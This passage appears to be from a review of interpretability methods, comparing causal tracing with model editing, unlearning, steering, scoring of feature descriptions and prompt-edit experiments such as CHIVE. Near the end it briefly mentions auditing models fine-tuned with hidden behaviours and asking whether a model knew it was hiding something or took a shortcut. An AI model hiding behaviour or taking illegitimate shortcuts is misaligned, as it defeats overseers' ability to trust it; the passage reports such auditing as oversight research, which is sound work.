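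In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new false answer more likely than the true one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. On average, across the tokens and layers tested, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also largest.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing effects and editing success can agree on average even if tracing does not show where to edit a particular fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the two for 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

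For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and kept the largest effect across tokens. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new false answer rose:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

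Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect adds almost nothing once the layer is known.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But tracing did not do much better on success with paraphrased prompts, a less saturated measure. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variation there, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

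The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Inserting a false answer differs from causal tracing, which restores a true answer after adding noise. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, using ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads an edit over several layers, and two kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the range across these four methods:

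| Task | Goal of the edit | Variation explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 points |
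| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 points |

The low figures for erasure are particularly surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help to remove it. Fact forcing, the task most similar to tracing, shows the strongest relationship, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results.

### Three explanations for the mismatch

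Causal tracing may be wrong about where models store facts. A restored hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have written, so a large effect does not show which weights supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues addressed this by restoring a hidden state while keeping later MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their noisy values. Restoring early states then lost its effect, which is good evidence that the middle MLPs help recall the fact.

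Other methods find the same region as causal tracing. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with a gradient-based measure and with the damage from zeroing MLP outputs.

The evidence for a particular layer is weaker. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the tracing peak for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". In a left-to-right model, later words cannot affect the activations at "The Eiffel Tower", so those activations are identical in both prompts. The difference in peaks must come from how the model processes the rest of the prompt, which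 means the peak cannot simply mark where the fact is in the weights.

Hase and colleagues favour a different explanation, that tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, which need not be the best place to change it. This fits the stronger relationship for fact forcing, but if the difference between tracing and editing fully explained the results, making the two tasks so similar should have strengthened the relationship more. Tracing also helps identify the best token to edit. Park and Jo found that edits in both diffusion models worked best at the last subject token, as predicted from tracing.

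*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example where the place to edit differs from the source of the information. In two tasks that required a model to track a changing state, editing one or two directions was enough to change that state. A single attention connection carried most of the update in one task, but no component accounted for more than 24% of it in the other.

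The third explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Paris". If nothing else affects these two logits, "Paris" is now 6 higher, although layer 15 still adds 4 to "Seattle". This would explain why ROME works at so many layers. Hase and colleagues summarise a related hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

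High rewrite scores fit this account but do not prove it, because they don't measure whether the original fact is still in the weights. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, tracing need not predict which of those layers is best to edit for a particular fact. But the conjecture would not explain why edits also work well outside the middle layers.

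### Later results on editing

Many editing methods still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. For example, *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a range of layers for each model, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. They edited every layer in turn, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer usually performed almost as well. On the zsRE question dataset in GPT-2 XL, its rewrite accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 100% when using the best layer for each fact.

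The layer chosen by tracing could be much worse. On a dataset of biographies, also in GPT-2 XL, the accuracies were:

| Choice of layer | Rewrite accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% |
| Best single layer | 82.6% |
| Layer chosen by gradients | 74.8% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% |

The two best rows come from trying every layer on the test facts, so they are upper limits rather than methods someone could use on new facts. The table also shows one of the less favourable cases for tracing. Datta and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 XL, their gradient method's overall editing score was on average only 1.9% higher than tracing's, and that tracing did better than choosing layers at random.

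Park and Jo found closer agreement in LLaDA, where tracing effects and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. But in Dream, the two patterns diverged after the early and middle layers, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly. Their correlations compare averages over many facts, so they do not contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts.

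### Unlearning and planted facts

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that this requires changing particular parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked equally well.

However, a model can stop producing a fact without losing it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which they knew where the information was. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

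Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from producing the planted details, but they mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, it erased the details well and resisted these attacks. This is good evidence that location matters for lasting removal, but it does not show that causal tracing would find the location. The details occupy individual weights scattered through the network, while tracing compares whole layers.

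How separately a model represents different knowledge matters, as well as where that knowledge is located. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and changed only the model. With all three algorithms, models with more separate representations could forget the target with less damage to their other knowledge.

### Steering selected heads and layers

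Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads whose activations best allowed a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Adding the average difference in activations between true and false answers to these heads worked far better than doing the same to random heads.

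Training the edits to be as effective as possible removed the advantage. Edits to 16 random heads then worked about as well as edits to the selected heads, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. Editing a single head was as effective for five of the 24 heads tested. The success of edits to the selected heads was therefore no evidence that the model represents truthfulness there. Because the heads were chosen with probes, this result is more informative about editing as a check than about causal methods of finding heads.

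Studies that select components by causal tests have had some success. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), steering causally important heads helped three vision-language models judge directional relations between objects, and steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. Steering the important heads also harmed general question answering more than steering the random heads did. The random heads received the same kind of steering as the important ones, so they might have done better with edits optimised for them by the kind of training that Wang and Veitch used.

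The benefit can also depend on the method of control. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) used activation patching to find important layers in audio-generation models. Restricting activation steering to those layers improved it, but restricting a method that changes weights to the same layers lowered its main score by 21–25%. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) used ablation and patching to identify important heads in a model for tabular data, but steering directions did not carry over to new cases. The paper attributes this to how the model works out each task from context, which may leave no fixed direction to steer.

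### When control is a fair test

Practical control is a fair test of an explanation only if the explanation predicts where a change should work. Meng and colleagues' explanation predicts that edits should work best, on average, in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and their results support this. Hase and colleagues' results are evidence against using each fact's tracing effect to choose which layer to edit. They are weaker evidence against Meng and colleagues' account of how the model recalls facts, because an edit may override the recall process.

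A successful edit is evidence for the chosen location only if equally well-optimised edits elsewhere do worse. The measure of success also has to match the claim. A new answer to the original prompt may be enough to show that the edit controls the output, but showing that the stored fact changed requires tests with paraphrases, related facts and attempts to recover the old answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary success rates fall sharply when the tests are closer to real use, so these rates can be misleading.

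If the aim is only to control the model, a small trial of the intervention may be more useful than an explanation. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tried to predict whether steering would change an answer without damaging related knowledge or general abilities. Static measures, such as how well a direction separated right answers from wrong ones, added little to the predictions. The response to weak steering best predicted the effect of stronger steering, which is unsurprising because the first is a milder version of the second. In the main experiment, even the best type of direction had the intended effect without such damage in only 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions.

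## Explanations in words scored against measured outcomes

Many explanations of a network are sentences rather than lists of components. Researchers use language models to describe thousands of neurons, or the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions. To score a sentence, researchers must derive a prediction from it and test whether it comes true.

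### Input-side and output-side scores

A description of a feature can be scored on how well it predicts when the feature is active (an input-side score) or how the model's output changes when a researcher removes or amplifies the feature (an output-side score).

A description can accurately capture when a feature is active but poorly predict its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model produces text about war. "Business competition" would therefore describe the feature's inputs well but its effect badly. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

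They score the two sides as follows:

- **Input side.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
- **Output side.** The model under study continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplify the feature. They repeat this with two random features. A judge model then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of text it matches, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

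Researchers usually describe a feature by summarising the texts that activate it most. For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, such descriptions passed the output-side test 49.2% of the time. Descriptions based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes passed 56.5% of the time, and those based on the tokens whose logits changed most when the feature was amplified passed 54.9%. The usual descriptions generally did better on the input-side test. Combining both kinds of evidence improved both scores.

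### An early test of GPT-4's descriptions

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) re-tested 300 of the best descriptions, all with a correlation of at least 0.8.

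On the input side, they measured two things:

precision = share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron

recall = share of texts activating the neuron that fit the description

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so they match the description. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001".

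Huang and colleagues tested the output side with interchange interventions. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on a prompt with another year should change the answer to match that other year. They found little or no sign that the neurons had the causal roles their descriptions implied. This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neuron to edit. It is weaker evidence that the neurons play no part in representing the concepts, because swapping one neuron may change nothing if the network spreads a concept over many.

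### Scores that cannot reject a wrong description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which input-side scores can detect a description that is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a neuron is active only on pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table also includes intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either:

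| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU singles out the right description.

They turned this into two sanity checks. The first randomly removes half of the labels that mark where a concept is present, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision–recall curve.

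Most of the failures come from neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one input in 10,000, a description that is twice as broad as it should be still has 99.99% accuracy, but its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

Correlation also failed when half the test inputs were chosen for having the highest activations, as in the OpenAI study. For a neuron that responds to dogs, the top texts all fit "animals", and few random texts mention an animal, so that overly broad description can still score well. On neurons with known functions, ordinary correlation was better than any other score at ranking right descriptions above wrong ones, reaching 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached only 0.66 when half the sample was top-activating inputs.

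Tests that use texts written to fit the description have the opposite bias. If a feature responds to all animals, sentences written for the description "dogs" will activate it, and the test may include no sentences about cats. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input-side test uses texts of this kind. Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as a minimum requirement, and the checks do not cover output-side scores.

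### Scoring both sides in 2026

Some later work reports both scores. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction. The model proposed several descriptions, another model wrote texts to fit each one, and training favoured the descriptions whose texts activated the feature most. They compared the results with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The table gives the pass rates at the second of the two layers they tested in each model:

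| Descriptions | Gemma 2 9B, input / output | Gemma 2 27B, input / output | Llama 3.1 8B, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 70.3% / 57.3% | 38.3% / 33.0% | 56.0% / 69.0% |
| Neuronpedia, written by GPT-5 | 86.3% / 64.0% | 46.7% / 40.0% | 77.3% / 75.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 84.3% / 72.3% | 51.0% / 38.3% | 77.7% / 77.0% |

In Gemma 2 27B, the output scores were close to the one third expected from guessing. In the other two models, SAEExplainer had the highest output scores even though its training rewarded only input-side success. This may be because it reads the feature's direction, which also determines what the feature adds to the residual stream.

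In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used activations to choose features and steering to label them. They looked for features in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish the model's default assistant from characters it plays. For each candidate, they generated 72 texts with the feature strongly amplified or suppressed, and a judge model looked for a consistent change. Amplifying one feature made characters repeatedly ask whether they could help. The feature's label therefore describes an observed effect, but the researchers steered at twice its highest recorded activation, so the effect may be weaker or different at the feature's natural strength.

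### Why ablating and steering one feature can disagree

Removing a feature and amplifying it answer different questions. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit difference for each unit of its activation:

| Activation on this input | Effect of ablating it | Effect of adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −6 | +2 |

Ablation measures what the feature contributes on this input, so it has no effect when the feature is inactive. Steering measures what increasing the feature would do, whether or not the model was using it. The two can also give different results for an active feature. If increases in activation above 3 have no effect on later layers, steering a feature upward from 3 changes nothing, but ablating it still lowers the logit difference by 6.

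Most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any one input, and including them can change how well importance estimates appear to match measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) studied features that GPT-2 small might use to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It compared the effects of ablating features with two kinds of importance estimate, one made separately for each sentence and the other averaged over many sentences. With inactive features included, the sentence-level estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the measured effects, and the averaged estimates had −0.27. Among active features only, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, so the apparent advantage of the sentence-level estimates came from separating inactive features from active ones.

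Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what caused a change in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, the importance estimates had an AUROC of 0.79 for identifying the features whose activations had changed (0.5 is chance). When they deleted the only emotional word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts, and they warn that features may carry the information even if an ablation has no effect. Their results come from one layer of one small model.

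A failed steering test is also ambiguous, because the label may be wrong, the feature may have little control over the output, or the intervention may have disrupted the model. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) amplified features and checked whether the generated text matched their labels. Amplifying a feature labelled "references to Paris" should produce more references to Paris. Success varied between features and models, and steering often made the text less coherent. On simple topics, steering with sparse-autoencoder features worked less well than steering with directions tied to single output tokens, probably in part because many of the features had wrong labels.

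### Training a model to predict patching results

A language model can learn to predict the result of a patch, with the measured result as the standard. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran Qwen3-8B on pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", copied an activation from the second run into the first, and recorded whether the answer changed from "France" and, if so, what it became.

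These outcomes became the training labels for a model called the explainer. It received the prompt, the location of the patch and the inserted activation, and had to predict the outcome in words, for example that the output would change to "Italy". Half the patches at each token position and in each group of layers changed the output, so the explainer could not predict from the location alone whether the output would change.

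In a second task, the explainer predicted what would happen to an answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed a hint from the prompt. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right, including the new answer:

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same outcomes | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

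Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two rows as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations, meaning information that an outside model lacks. But their experiments on feature descriptions suggest that an outside model can do just as well if its activations are similar. Other 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as the model itself did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse, but improved much more when it started training with a map from the smaller model's activations to its own. On the hint task, Qwen may also have an advantage simply because it can work out how it would answer the question without the hint.

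A correct prediction shows that the explainer can forecast the effect of a particular patch, but it does not show why the patch has that effect. An explainer could recognise "Rome" in the inserted activation, recall that Rome is in Italy, and then only need to judge whether patches at that location usually succeed. A perfect explainer would also correctly predict the result of a patch that worked through a pathway the model does not normally use.

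To get enough changed answers, Li and colleagues averaged activations over a group of layers and inserted the average at every layer in the group, so the explainer learned about an intervention that differs from ordinary patching at a single layer. The researchers recommend checking models' descriptions of themselves against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high.

### Testing explanations by changing the prompt

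Explanations can also be tested by changing the model's input rather than its activations. An explanation is counterfactually simulatable if it helps someone predict what the model would do on a changed input. Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rewrite a text, changing one concept while keeping related concepts the same.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for behaviours found mostly in real user conversations. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

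1. Run the model under study 30 times on each of thousands of prompts.
2. Have an investigator model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a response.
3. Have the investigator run 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

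In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns a random whole number below "max" with "min" added to it. For the inputs 10 and 2, the results range from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The investigator concluded that Gemma relied on what the names suggested instead of the arithmetic.

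Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as labels, rather than such explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard items in between. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a change of 50 points.

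The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when another model made the same edit.

### Three tools that did not improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations help predict these outcomes. A predictor model saw the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

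- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a chosen token, with a label for each.

The AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B were:

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
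| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either, and more tool calls, more tokens per call or better prompts made no difference.

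The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe the prompt feature and the behaviour without connecting them. They examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found the causal link stated explicitly for only three. Weaker clues were more common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

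The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied this name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

### What the null result covers

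The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden behaviour. In those studies, the tools could reveal a concept missing from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part matters.

The experiment also excluded tools that intervene, because a predictor that could edit the prompt could run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and steering or patching could come close to that. The results don't show whether patching would help. Nobody knows the best possible score either, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

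Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. Developers more often use these tools to ask whether a model knew it was hiding something, and editing the prompt can't settle that directly. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that such claims usually imply a counterfactual. For example, the claim that a model considered a shortcut legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut had it thought otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them with an intervention.

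People often defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to show that the tools never produce a surprising hypothesis.

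CHIVE also found no evidence of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same pair. One possible reason for the difference is that the CHIVE behaviours are so varied that both models were still learning general facts about the target.

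### Prompt edits and activation edits as standards

Editing the prompt avoids one of the main problems with patching, which is that it can set activations to values the network could not produce itself. The model processes the edited prompt in the ordinary way, so even if the text is unusual, the result is real behaviour on a real input.

This experiment is limited because it tests behaviour instead of mechanism. Renaming the parameters shows that the names matter to Gemma's mistake, but at least two mechanisms would explain this. Gemma might never work out the range, or it might work it out correctly and then let the names override the result. Neutral names would prevent the error in either case. To distinguish the two mechanisms, a researcher would have to look for the correct range inside the network and test whether it affects the answer.

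A prompt edit can also change more than one thing. Replacing "max" and "min" removes the suggestion of a range, but it makes the function look less like the many random-number functions in Gemma's training data. The results for "upper" and "lower" help separate these two effects, because those names suggest a range but aren't the usual ones. CHIVE's filter removed about 10% of claims because the edit changed several factors, but the filter relies on a judge model to detect such edits.

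Activation edits can target a more specific part of the computation. A researcher can leave every word in place and change only the activation said to hold the upper limit. Like a prompt edit, this can still change more than one thing, because the activation may carry other information. Unlike a prompt edit, it can also push activations outside their natural range. The two methods have different weaknesses, so they can check each other. Suppose the explanation is that Gemma stores "max" as the upper limit at a certain layer. Patching in the activation from the "a" and "b" version should then prevent the mistake, and other names that suggest a range should produce a similar activation there. Li and colleagues trained explainers to predict both kinds of outcome, but as separate tasks, so their scores do not show whether one explanation could predict both.
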